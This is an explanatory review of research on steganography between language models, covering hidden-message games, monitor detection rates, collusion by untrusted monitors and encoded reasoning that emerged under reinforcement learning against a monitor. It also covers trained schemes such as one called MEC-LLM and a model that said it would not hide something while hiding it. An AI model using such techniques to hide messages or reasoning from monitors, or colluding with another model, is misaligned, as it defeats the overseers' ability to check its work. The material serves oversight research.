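# Do hidden-message games predict covert communication between deployed AI systems?

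## What the games test and what it would mean for a result to transfer

A hidden-message game tests whether language models can pass information through ordinary-looking text without an observer noticing. One model, the encoder, writes a text with a short message hidden in it. A second model, the decoder, tries to recover the message, and a third, the overseer, reads the same text and tries to detect whether it contains one. This technique is called steganography, and it differs from encryption in that it hides the existence of a message rather than just making it unreadable to outsiders. The harmless text around the message is called the cover text, and the amount of hidden information, measured in bits, is called the payload.

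Hidden-message games matter because much AI oversight consists of reading what AI systems write. When several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) work together, a monitor can read the messages they exchange. A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In untrusted monitoring, a developer uses a capable model to watch another model, often a copy of itself, even though the monitoring model may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue aims its developers did not intend. All of these methods become less reliable if models can write things that the reader misses. The games are simplified versions of these settings, so how well their results transfer depends on what the simplification leaves out.

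### The prisoners' problem

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the open scientific study of the subject to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan in letters that seem harmless. In Simmons's version, the warden lets letters through because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter.

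Simmons had a practical case in mind in which, according to Anderson, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might hide the forbidden information inside a permitted report. A country that builds both the sensor and the receiving station has a motive and a code before the first transmission, so the only open question is whether the inspectors will notice. Simmons's prisoners likewise want to escape and, in the usual treatment, already share a secret key. Language-model games have kept the assumption that the sender starts with a motive and a code. That assumption is safe in arms control, but much less so when the sender is a deployed model that nobody asked to hide anything.

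Security researchers normally assume that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key, so the designer of a game has to decide how much the overseer knows. They also distinguish a passive warden, who reads messages and raises the alarm, from an active one, who alters them. Anderson's example of an active warden is a wartime postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

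### One trial and its two scores

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran several thousand trials of the usual design. The experimenter gives the encoder an everyday request, such as one for travel advice, along with a short private message and a rule for turning the message into a pattern in the text. The most familiar rule is to spell out the message in the first letters of successive sentences. The encoder answers the request and uses the rule to hide the message in its answer. The experimenter then gives the decoder the answer, the original request and the rule, but not the message. The decoder writes down its guess at the message, and a program compares the guess with the original, ignoring capitalization and any characters that aren't letters.

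End-to-end recovery is the share of trials that end in a match. Tailor and colleagues used three commercial models and six rules, with 400 texts for each combination of model and rule, and had each model decode its own texts. The models recovered 4,821 of the 7,200 messages, or 67%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 89%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 59%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini recovered 53%.

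Tailor and colleagues mainly argue that this score combines things that should be measured separately. A program that tried a fixed set of reading procedures could reconstruct the message from 168 texts where the decoder had failed, so a failed trial does not prove that the encoder failed. Successful trials can also be misleading. Tailor and colleagues edited some texts so that the hidden message changed by a single character, then gave them to Gemini 3.5 Flash with unchanged instructions. In 58 such trials, the model returned the edited message four times and the original 44 times. In one, the phrase "media molds us" had become "meeia molds us", and the model returned the original phrase. The decoder was probably guessing plausible phrases to some extent, and the standard score gives full credit for a correct guess. For another 946 successful recoveries, the program found no encoding it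 recognised, and the message did not appear openly in the text. Tailor and colleagues leave those cases unresolved.

The other score is the overseer's detection rate, the share of message-carrying texts that it flags. An overseer that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the rate means little without the share of innocent texts flagged. The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on how common hidden messages are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer flags 90% of message-carrying texts and 5% of innocent ones. In a game where half the texts carry a message, about 95% of its flags are correct. If the same overseer is deployed where one text in 10,000 carries a message, fewer than one flag in 500 is correct.

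Covert communication requires the receiver to recover the message and the overseer to miss it in the same text. Separate recovery and detection rates don't always show how often both happen. If decoders recover 80% of messages and overseers flag 30% of the texts, the share both recovered and unflagged could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It is probably closer to 50% if patterns that are easy to decode are also easy to spot. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem in its group tests by scoring how often sender and receiver jointly keep the payload secret with overseers present.

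### Where the roles fit and where they do not

The three roles carry over to real deployments with varying success.

| In the game | Agents exchanging messages | Monitored chain of thought | Untrusted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | An agent writing to another | The model as it reasons | The model under watch |
| Decoder | The agent that reads the message | The same model, later in its reasoning | The monitor |
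| Overseer | A separate monitor | A separate monitor | None, unless a person or a trusted model checks both |
| Message supplied by the experimenter | Whatever would help the agents coordinate | No message as such, only steps of a computation | Perhaps no more than "let this one pass" |
| Rule supplied by the experimenter | Nobody supplies one | The model's own habits | Habits in common, if the monitor is a copy |

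The fit is closest for agents exchanging messages. Motwani and colleagues describe a network of agents, each with its own objective, and an outside monitor that watches their channels. They distinguish a monitor that can only read the channels from one that can also read each agent's internal state and rerun the agent to see what it would do. Either kind may be passive or active. All three roles in the game have a counterpart here, but the experimenter does not. Before two agents can use a hidden channel, they have to agree on a set of possible messages and on ways to encode and decode them, without openly discussing it. In a game, the experimenter settles all this in the instructions.

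With a chain of thought, the encoder and decoder are the same model. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) treat the model's reasoning as a signal from a sender to a receiver, observed by an auditor, but they distinguish this from one model informing another. The danger is steganographic reasoning, in which a model carries out a computation inside text that appears to be about something else. Nobody gave the model a message at the start, so there is nothing to compare the output with and no direct equivalent of end-to-end recovery. Anwar and colleagues propose looking at behaviour instead. If the text helps the model with a task more than it helps an equally capable reader who lacks the code, the text contains something that the second reader cannot use.

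The overseer's side of the game is also harder to reproduce in this setting. In a game, the experimenter knows which texts are clean. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a clean sample of real reasoning is circular, because it requires already knowing which chains of thought hide something. The overseer can't simply use a sample from another model, since normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training methods.

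Untrusted monitoring fits the scheme poorly for a different reason. The monitor is supposed to be the overseer, but if it is willing to collude, it becomes the decoder and no overseer remains. A high detection rate in a game shows that a model can notice hidden messages when it is trying to, but not that it will report a message meant for itself. A monitor that is better at noticing such messages is also better placed to receive them. A game with an honest overseer is therefore mostly relevant to whoever audits the two models from outside, if anyone does. The payload may also be tiny, since the watched model only needs to indicate which piece of work the monitor should approve.

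### What it means for a result to transfer

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a chapter written for researchers on teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguish internal from external validity. An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference observed in that experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. They regard internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret any experiment, and external validity as a question that no one can answer completely.

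The single-character edits test internal validity by checking whether recovery came from the hidden message. External validity is whether the result would hold for other models, settings, treatments and measurements. The models tested may be older, smaller or differently trained than the ones in use. The setting is a short prompt with nothing at stake, and the treatment is an instruction to hide something, together with a rule for doing it. The games measure recovery and detection, but people care about whether agents coordinate on something harmful. Tailor and colleagues therefore limit their findings to prompted communication under the models, rules, tasks and settings they used.

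Campbell and Stanley also warn that features which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other, as they clearly do in the games. Supplying the message and the rule lets an experimenter score thousands of trials automatically, but a deployed model would have to come up with both by itself. Campbell and Stanley also describe what they call reactive arrangements, where the artificial circumstances of an experiment alter the effect, so that the result is little guide to how the same treatment affects people in ordinary life. A prompt that announces an exercise in hiding messages is a strongly reactive arrangement.

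A result can transfer without holding everywhere. Results from a game in which two agents negotiate a contract might apply to deployed agents that negotiate contracts and to very little else, and still be useful to the people who deploy those agents.

Hidden-message games can be used to make two predictions, which fail for different reasons. The first is that models that succeed in a game will communicate covertly in deployment. Success is evidence that a model can communicate covertly under the conditions of the test (capability). It is not evidence that the model would try to without being asked (propensity), or that it would have a channel, a receiver that can read the code, and an overseer it can get past (opportunity).

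The other prediction is that models which fail in a game will not communicate covertly in deployment. This depends on elicitation, the prompting, examples or training that experimenters use to bring out a model's best performance. With weak elicitation, a poor result can greatly understate a model's ability. Tailor and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to decode 72 texts written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it recovered five messages under the original instructions. When they added instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols, it recovered 57 messages from the same texts. GPT-5.4-mini improved less, from 16 to 30, and lost eight messages it had previously recovered, so even a score obtained with good instructions is not necessarily the most a model can do.

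### A bookkeeping formula

The following formula is introduced here for bookkeeping and comes from none of the studies. It applies to a single occasion, such as one message from one agent to another, and assumes that nothing gets across without a shared code:

$$P(\text{covert communication}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{shared code} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{delivered unnoticed} \mid \text{both})$$

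The first factor is propensity. The second, sharing a code, and the third, getting a message past an overseer, each depend on both capability and opportunity. Most games fix the first two factors at 1 by telling the encoder to hide a message and giving both sides the code, and then measure the third.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 65% of messages in a game arrive unnoticed, that deployed models would attempt covert communication on 1% of occasions, and that a model which attempts it shares a code with its receiver 20% of the time. Covert messages would then arrive unnoticed on 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.0013 of occasions, or about one in 770. That is 500 times smaller than the game score, and it holds only if the 65% rate also applies to texts, overseers and payloads unlike those in the game.

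Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the attempt rate, which the game doesn't measure. A perfect game score would raise the estimate only from 0.0013 to 0.002, while an attempt rate ten times higher would raise it to 0.013. Even 0.0013 is not negligible at scale, since a million messages would contain about 1,300 successful covert ones on average. That average may be a poor guide, though, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Attempts could be absent for months and then appear everywhere once some common circumstance triggers them.

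The formula does not require the factors to be independent, and they probably are not. Motwani and colleagues describe a model that refused to pass on insider information until it had a code that the overseer seemed to lack, so having a code can raise the attempt rate. The second factor is also not always exactly 1 in the games. Tailor and colleagues' rules did not fully specify how the pattern should appear in the text. From 158 texts that used one unprescribed pattern, nearly all of them written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that model recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. All three worked from the same rule, so Gemini 3.5 Flash as writer and as reader evidently shared more than the written rule.

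A high game score implies nothing about deployment until we also have estimates of the first two factors, the models' willingness and the quality of their code. A score near zero brings the whole product close to zero whatever those two factors are. But this is reassuring only if the third factor, which the game measures, is no higher in deployment than it was in the game, and a weak prompt or an unusually alert overseer is enough to make the game's figure too low.

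## The case that success in the games is an early warning

Even if a game score can't measure how often deployed models communicate covertly, it may help developers decide when to start preparing for it. Motwani and colleagues want their results used as this kind of early warning. Researchers give the models a motive and a code in the game, so they can detect the ability before anyone sees it in use. If the ability also grows as models become generally more capable, a modest score today implies a higher one soon. Defences take time to build, so a developer who waits for the first real case will have none ready. Motwani and colleagues therefore recommend developing countermeasures "*before* such capabilities arise".

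This argument does not require current models to be dangerous. Motwani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that monitoring and ordinary security measures were probably enough to contain the models of the time. They worry that the third factor in the formula above, getting a message past the overseer, is rising steadily while nobody can rule out a sudden rise in the other two. Within a single release, a new training method might make models more willing to hide things, and it would then matter a great deal if they were already good at hiding them.

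### The founding study

Motwani and colleagues divided their tests into individual and group tests. The individual tests measure skills a model would need to hide messages, such as applying a cipher or settling on the same code as a copy of itself without discussion. The group tests are hidden-message games.

In the main group test, the sender had to pass a secret word to the receiver. The sender and receiver, but not the overseer, saw a paragraph from a Wikipedia article written in December 2023, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. The sender wrote a short text that worked the secret word into material from the paragraph. A round succeeded if the receiver named the word and the overseer did not.

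The table lists each model's results next to its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last three columns show how often a model and its copy independently chose the same code when the code was simple, complex, or written as a computer program.

| Model | MMLU | Word passed undetected | Same simple code | Same complex code | Same program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4 | 0% | – | – | – |
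| Llama 2 7B | 44.4 | 9% | 6% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.9 | 7% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6 | 16% | 12% | 8% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 18% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 26% | 56% | 16% | 22% |

These models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The early-warning argument is based on the upward trend in the scores. They rose most sharply in the cipher tests, where GPT-4 encoded and decoded text correctly 92% of the time with one common scheme and 54% with another. No earlier model managed more than 1% with either.

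### Equal models with unequal information

Motwani and colleagues state in their introduction that steganographic ability is increasing with general capability, "outpacing equally capable overseer models", but when they discuss their results, they say only that the balance "may shift" towards the colluding models. The results better support this more cautious claim.

The overseer may have been as capable as the other two models, but it had less information. When Motwani and colleagues ran an earlier OpenAI test that gave the decoder and the overseer the same information, fewer than 10% of messages got through undetected. The missing paragraph probably explains a good part of the gap between that figure and GPT-4's 26%, but it may not explain all of it, because the two tests differ in other ways too. Deployed agents could well share documents or earlier conversations that their monitor never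 sees, but a developer can often fix this by showing the monitor the same material, without needing a more capable monitor.

The overseer was also told that the text contained a hidden word and asked to name it. In the example that Motwani and colleagues print, the secret word is "jellyfish", and the sender writes about a musician whose songs resemble a sea creature drifting in the current. The receiver identifies the word, but the overseer answers with the musician's name, so the round counts as undetected. A deployed monitor wouldn't have to name the word, since it could flag a text about pop music that keeps mentioning marine life. But it also wouldn't have been told that this particular text contained a secret. The scores don't show whether these differences made the overseer's task harder or easier than real monitoring overall.

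Another problem with "outpacing" is that the score rises whenever receivers get better at decoding, even if overseers keep up with senders. The difference between receivers can be large, as it was for the three decoders that Tailor and colleagues compared on identical texts. To show that hiding is outpacing detection, an experimenter would have to hold the receiver fixed and vary the sender and overseer together.

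### What the trend says about the next model

Motwani and colleagues hoped their method would let researchers extrapolate to future models in similar settings. Across the six models, the share of words passed undetected rises with the MMLU score, with a correlation of about 0.86. But six models is a very small sample, and there are large exceptions. Llama 2 70B scored far higher than Llama 2 7B on MMLU but slightly lower in the game. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B had almost the same MMLU score, yet Mixtral passed more than twice as many words.

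Results on the individual tests are even more uneven. Motwani and colleagues describe agreement on both simple and complex codes as highly correlated with benchmark performance. But for complex codes, the correlation with MMLU in their own figures is about −0.16, because the smallest model with a score did as well as GPT-4. Setting the randomness of GPT-4's output to zero raised its agreement with its copy on a program from 22% to 40%, but lowered their agreement on a simple code from 56% to 40%. These changes are larger than most of the differences between models.

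Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that they report no error bars. If, for example, each model had played 100 rounds of the main game, the eight-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance alone produces fairly often. The rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is much too large to be chance, but GPT-2 probably scored zero because it couldn't follow the instructions at all.

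A better test of the extrapolation is whether later models improved, and it seems they did. In 2024, GPT-4 could perform standard encryption only with a tool for running code, and Motwani and colleagues judged the most advanced hiding methods to be out of reach. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents with web search, code execution and similar tools now build working covert channels. Simple methods have become easier too. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that several current models, given a description of the method and a few examples, could hide supplied values accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion. A mid-sized model they trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned to do this almost perfectly within about a hundred steps.

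So the general forecast was right, but turning it into a prediction about a particular model is much harder. GPT-4's 26% and the 67% that Tailor and colleagues measured in 2026 don't form a trend, because the 2026 game had no overseer and gave the decoder an explicit rule. Comparisons within a single study can mislead as well. When Tailor and colleagues asked for a message spelled out in the first letters of every other sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 placed all the letters correctly in 262 of 400 texts and GPT-5.4-mini in only 17. But 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's texts were too short to hold the message. When every sentence carried a letter, the two models scored about the same, at 221 and 210. A trend line based on the every-other-sentence rule would therefore partly track how long each model's answers tend to be.

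Larger models don't always learn faster. Schulz and colleagues trained six models on worked examples of hidden messages. The largest, Inkling, needed 1,000 training steps to become accurate, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500. They also left Anthropic's Claude models out of most of their prompting tests because these often refused to take part. Refusals are a problem for an early-warning system because if a developer trains its models to decline such requests, their scores will fall even if the underlying ability is still growing.

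### From instructions to training pressure

In all of these results, researchers told or trained the models to hide something. The early-warning case is stronger if models also do this unasked. The usual evidence is *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) by Mathew and colleagues, where, according to Schulz and colleagues, hidden messaging emerged under reinforcement learning against a monitor. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever earns the most reward, so if a message helps with the task and the monitor penalises it only when it is visible, training can favour hiding it. Developers use reinforcement learning routinely, so this setup is closer to real conditions than a prompt that sets up a game.

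*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) shows how this kind of pressure works inside one model's chain of thought. The researchers rewarded a model for correct answers and penalised it whenever its reasoning contained certain words. In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". It began using two arbitrary letters instead and answered correctly 98% of the time. When the researchers inserted a fixed letter into its reasoning, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, which shows that the model was relying on the letters. In another task, where certain names were forbidden, a model also replaced names that had never been penalised in training.

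Skaf and colleagues point out that their monitor only matched strings of text and was much simpler than those a developer might use. The models were also small, with three and seven billion parameters, and only one of the three main runs on the coin task succeeded within six hours. The researchers had made success easier by introducing the penalties gradually and penalising very short reasoning. The models developed encoded reasoning, which people may find hard to read but which isn't disguised as innocent text, so a reader who saw the unexplained letters would know that something was odd. Schulz and colleagues accept that training against a monitor has produced both hidden messaging and encoded reasoning, but they reject the inference that steganographic reasoning will follow, because they found it much harder to teach.

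Motwani and colleagues give a general argument for why such pressure might arise. Suppose that an agent's objective is the sum of a main goal $g$, such as investment returns, and a term $h$ that penalises it for breaking the rules. If collusion increases $g$, and secret collusion leaves $h$ unchanged because nobody notices, then secret collusion scores higher than honest behaviour. No intention to deceive is needed, only optimisation of a badly specified objective. This is valid, but it assumes that secret collusion is never caught. If collusion gains the agents $G$ and the overseer catches it with probability $d$ and imposes a penalty $L$, it pays only when

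$$G > d \times L.$$

A 26% success rate in a game doesn't show that covert communication would work in any deployment. The overseer there may catch more hidden messages than the one in the game, and agents gain nothing from sending messages that their partners don't understand.

Motwani and colleagues also tried to create this incentive directly. They trained two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo on biased hiring decisions in which every applicant from a certain university got the same result. The two models then had to agree on a candidate, but only one could see which university each applicant had attended. Without an overseer, that model passed the information on indirectly, as the researchers had expected. When an overseer was added that penalised any mention of universities or signs of bias, the models changed what they wrote to avoid the penalty, but they never learned to pass on the one bit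 of information they needed. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 and similar models lacked the ability to do so.

The study reports no success rates for this experiment, so the result is weak evidence. Still, the experiment is the closest the study comes to testing whether success in the game transfers. GPT-4 could get a whole word past an overseer when the prompt supplied the task and some private material to work with, but models of the same generation failed to pass a single bit when they had a reason to hide it and had to devise the code themselves.

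### How much warning the games can give

The claim that defences take time is the easiest part of the argument to accept, because the obvious defences are incomplete. In paraphrasing, for example, another model rewords each message before delivering it. This destroys patterns in spelling or word choice, but it has to preserve the meaning or the agents can't do their work. Motwani and colleagues prove that an ideal paraphraser limits the hidden information to the entropy of the meaning, which measures how much free choice the sender has over what to say. If a sender can choose among four equally likely and equally acceptable things to say, at most two bits can get through.

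Motwani and colleagues present this as a weakness of paraphrasing, but they prove only an upper limit, and they expect real senders to fall short of it. How much that matters depends on the size of the secret. Two bits are too few for a password but enough for a signal to a colluding monitor. The jellyfish message would also have a fair chance of surviving paraphrasing, because the clue was in the subject matter.

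The games can therefore justify starting work on defences, and the improvement since 2024 suggests that it was right to recommend this. They are much less useful for deciding when to restrict a deployment. Motwani and colleagues call for continuous evaluation but name no score at which a developer should act. Such a threshold would be hard to set because the same score can mean very different things depending on what the overseer knows. Repeating the hiring experiment would probably give a more useful signal. If current models transmitted the bit that their predecessors couldn't, they would have found both a reason to hide something and a way to do it, and the main game doesn't test whether models can find either.

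## The case that the games mislead, by exaggerating or by understating

One complaint about hidden-message games is that they exaggerate what models could do in deployment, because researchers give the models help they wouldn't have there. Another is that the games understate it, because researchers only ask models to hide messages, when training would make them much better at it. Both complaints can apply to the same experiment, and then it isn't obvious whether to adjust the score up or down.

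### Help that a deployed model would not have

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the help given to frontier models of the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its message-passing experiments followed the usual design, with a monitor as overseer. Under standard conditions, the encoder had no private space to plan in and no agreement with the decoder about a code. The researchers then offered two kinds of help: a scratchpad where the encoder could draft its answer out of the monitor's sight, and a scheme agreed between encoder and decoder.

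Under standard conditions, the models could not get even short messages past the monitor, but with the extra help they could. Zolkowski and colleagues called these abilities nascent and thought they would probably fail against a well-designed monitor.

Without an agreed scheme, the decoder has to guess which feature of the text carries the message, which pushes the encoder towards obvious codes that the monitor can guess too. A language model also writes from left to right, so it can't go back to repair a sentence that starts with the wrong letter unless it has a scratchpad to draft in. A score obtained with both an agreed scheme and a scratchpad therefore leaves out most of the difficulty that an ordinary deployed assistant would face.

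Games also give the models help that is easier to overlook. Tailor and colleagues, who took their encoder prompt and stock of messages from Zolkowski and colleagues, told the decoder that the text contained a message and that it was a phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters. A deployed agent reading another agent's report usually has no reason to look for a hidden phrase.

The scoring can be generous as well. The table shows how many of 400 messages each model recovered from its own texts under each of Tailor and colleagues' rules. Base64, hexadecimal and binary are standard ways to rewrite text as other characters, and letter substitution swaps each letter for another. The last column counts the texts that contained the encoded message written out as a string of code characters or as scrambled words.

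| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Code written out literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters of sentences | 316 | 243 | 395 | – |
| First letters of every other sentence | 288 | 35 | 380 | – |
| Base64 | 345 | 330 | 341 | 891 of 1,200 |
| Hexadecimal | 290 | 324 | 343 | 601 of 1,200 |
| Binary | 20 | 52 | 331 | 32 of 1,200 |
| Letter substitution | 152 | 286 | 350 | 385 of 1,200 |

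GPT-5.4-mini recovered 330 of its Base64 messages, and 329 of the texts contained the literal Base64 string. Its recovery score therefore mostly shows that it can write and read Base64, not that it can hide a message. A model might disguise the string as a reference number or part of a link, but an overseer would still have an obvious place to look. Zolkowski and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring detection as well as recovery.

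### How much of the help newer models still need

The models in these experiments have improved since 2025, and they now seem to need less help. Schulz and colleagues switched off their models' reasoning, so they had no scratchpad, and asked for only an opening sentence or two on an everyday topic. In one test, the models had to hide ten supplied values, each drawn from five symbols, or about 23 bits in total (10 × log₂ 5). Several combinations of model and code were both accurate and covert, where covert means that the monitor rated the text 3 out of 10 or lower for suspicion. GPT-5.5 could hide supplied values when given only a description of the task and no examples.

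The researchers still supplied the scheme, and most of their codes used formatting rather than wording. Formatting codes don't change the sentences, so they require less planning. A scratchpad probably matters more when the code determines how each sentence begins.

The patterns that Tailor and colleagues did not prescribe also went beyond the help they gave. Under the binary rule, some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's texts carried the message in the lengths of words and others in their first letters. A monitor rated how suspicious these texts were, seeing the request and the answer but not the message or the rule. Tailor and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen message-carrying text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

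The monitor's AUC was 0.98 for the word-length texts, which is unsurprising given that one of them praised a sports league for "huge gains via huge news deals made now with few bad weeks". Its AUC was only 0.72 for the first-letter texts, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash could read 158 of the 162. The two groups of texts answered somewhat different requests, so the type of code may not explain the whole gap. But a capable model apparently found a code that it could read and the monitor often missed, although it was told only to use binary.

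Deployed models can also get help, such as a scratchpad or an agreed code, without anyone deciding to give it to them. Many models already reason in a scratchpad before they answer, and a monitor that reads the messages between agents may never see that reasoning. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of models, but not others, developed an agreed code from only repeated feedback on whether their joint task had succeeded.

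The complaint that the games exaggerate is therefore strongest for a single message between agents that have never worked together, where the developer can read the sender's reasoning. It is much weaker for agents that cooperate for weeks and reason in private.

### Why a failed prompt proves little

A capable model can fail a hidden-message game because of weak elicitation, because it refuses to take part, or because the code is awkward to use.

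In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) tested both prompting and training. Prompted models reached up to 65% accuracy with 24-bit messages, and open models they trained reached up to 60% with 4-bit messages. A 4-bit message has only 16 possible values, compared with nearly 17 million for a 24-bit one, so at first sight training did worse than prompting.

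These figures don't support that conclusion, because they don't compare one model before and after training. The training also used reinforcement learning, in which a model can't be rewarded for using a code until it happens to find one that works. Karpov and colleagues found that explicit guidance on how to encode a message improved performance markedly. Their results suggest that showing a model a method can help more than rewarding it for finding one, and a game that does neither may badly understate what the model can do.

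Tailor and colleagues' experiments show that models can fail to decode a hidden message because they lack one narrow skill, extracting the symbols from the text. For the 72 texts by Gemini 3.5 Flash that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini struggled to decode, the researchers marked the relevant passage, explained the procedure, and asked the two models only to copy out the hidden symbols. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied them correctly from 31 texts and GPT-5.4-mini from 29. When given the correct symbols instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 reconstructed 56 of the messages and GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72. With the word-length pattern, neither model extracted the symbols from any of 12 texts, but when given the symbols, Claude Haiku 4.5 reconstructed 11 of the messages and GPT-5.4-mini all 12.

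So the models mostly understood the code but couldn't reliably count letters or copy initials. A short program can do both perfectly. An agent given the ability to run code might go from failing to decoding almost perfectly without improving in any other way, and a test without tools wouldn't predict that.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. *NEST* (2026), a study of whether models can hide their reasoning, reports that in rare cases GPT-5.2 said it would not hide something while hiding it. Claude models often refused Schulz and colleagues' other tests, but Claude Sonnet 5 took part when the values were hidden in the solutions to a packing puzzle. The refusals evidently depend on how the request looks, so a differently worded game would have produced a different score.

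### What training adds

The broadest evidence on training comes from *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 18 known schemes for hiding messages. The schemes work by choosing between synonyms, rearranging sentences, using the structure of a text, or shaping the probabilities with which the model picks its words. The researchers taught models these schemes through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, so the models didn't have to discover them.

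The models learned schemes that hide a message through small choices made one at a time, such as which of two synonyms to write. For two of these synonym-type schemes, the bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that came out wrong, ranged from 0.7% to 3.2% in one and from 0.2% to 1.7% in the other. Low error rates can make a scheme look more reliable than it is, because a single wrong bit may spoil a message. If errors were independent, a 24-bit message would arrive intact about 95% of the time at the lowest of these rates and 46% at the highest.

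Schemes that need control over a text's structure or its overall distribution of words were far less reliable, and several that generate text from scratch collapsed during training. The difficulty may lie in planning, because a structural scheme requires the model to keep track of the whole text, while choosing a synonym requires it to know only the next bit of the hidden message.

Small and mid-sized models often matched larger ones on the schemes that could be learned, and model size was not the main influence on performance. This complicates the early-warning argument. When Motwani and colleagues prompted their models, the more capable ones generally did better, so a developer might assume that a small model that fails the game is safe. But after fine-tuning, that model may hide messages as well as a large one.

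Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, give an idea of how much training this can take. They fine-tuned open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to hide a four-letter secret in a summary of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The test secrets never appeared in training, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising a list. They report state-of-the-art recovery of the secrets, but they used 1.5 million training examples for the smaller models and 100,000 for the large one. They describe the secrets as 32-bit, counting eight bits per letter, but there are only 456,976 four-letter strings, so each secret carries a little under 19 bits of information.

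### A model built to hide as much as theory allows

*StegoBench* tests which existing schemes a model can learn. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) instead starts from the most information that any undetectable scheme could carry. Its researchers built MEC-LLM by adding a few trainable layers to an ordinary language model, then trained those layers to approach that limit.

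The theory comes from *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2023). A coupling links two random quantities, here the secret message and the text, without changing the distribution of either. If the texts have exactly the distribution they would have had with no message, an observer who sees only the texts cannot tell whether they contain one. The paper proves that a scheme is perfectly secure in this sense if and only if a coupling produces it.

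Many couplings are useless, including the one where message and text are unrelated. The information that a text $X$ gives about a message $M$ is

$$I(M;X) = H(M) + H(X) - H(M,X),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The coupling can't change $H(M)$ or $H(X)$, so the way to pass on more information is to make the joint entropy $H(M,X)$ as small as possible. That is why the best schemes use a minimum-entropy coupling.

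Suppose a model normally writes "big" three times in four and "large" the rest of the time. If a one-bit message fully determined the word, "large" would appear half the time, and a patient observer would notice the change. The best undetectable scheme keeps the original frequencies and conveys only about 0.31 bits. The capacity for hidden messages therefore depends on how much the model's wording normally varies.

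MEC-LLM hid random 128-bit secrets, the length of a common type of encryption key, at about 1.8 bits per token. A classifier that saw only the text separated its output from ordinary output with an AUC of 0.62. A classifier with access to the model's full output probabilities separated them perfectly (AUC 1.00), so the hiding worked only against observers without that access. Rewording the text with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the bit error rate from 12.8% to 48.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which destroyed the channel.

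Even before rewording, MEC-LLM has an error rate of 12.8%. About 16 of the 128 bits would be wrong on average, so a secret would almost never arrive intact unless the sender added redundancy. If the errors were independent, even an ideal error-correcting code would leave at most about 45% of the nominal rate. MEC-LLM therefore approaches the theoretical limits of secrecy and capacity but reaches neither, though it still achieves much more than anyone has by simply asking a model to hide a message.

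### When trained success matters

These results show that models can learn to hide messages when researchers deliberately train them to. Researchers wrote the examples for *StegoBench*, and they added layers to MEC-LLM and gave those layers an explicit objective. Developers don't ordinarily train assistants on a million texts with secrets in them, so the results are evidence about deployed systems only where something would give those systems similar training.

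One possibility is that an attacker trains a model to hide messages. Anyone can fine-tune an open model and release the altered version, and the MEC-LLM work includes a demonstration model that leaks secrets from its own instructions. The model needs no prior inclination to hide things, because the attacker can train it to. For this threat, the relevant results are those from trained models, and a model's failure to hide messages when only prompted is not reassuring.

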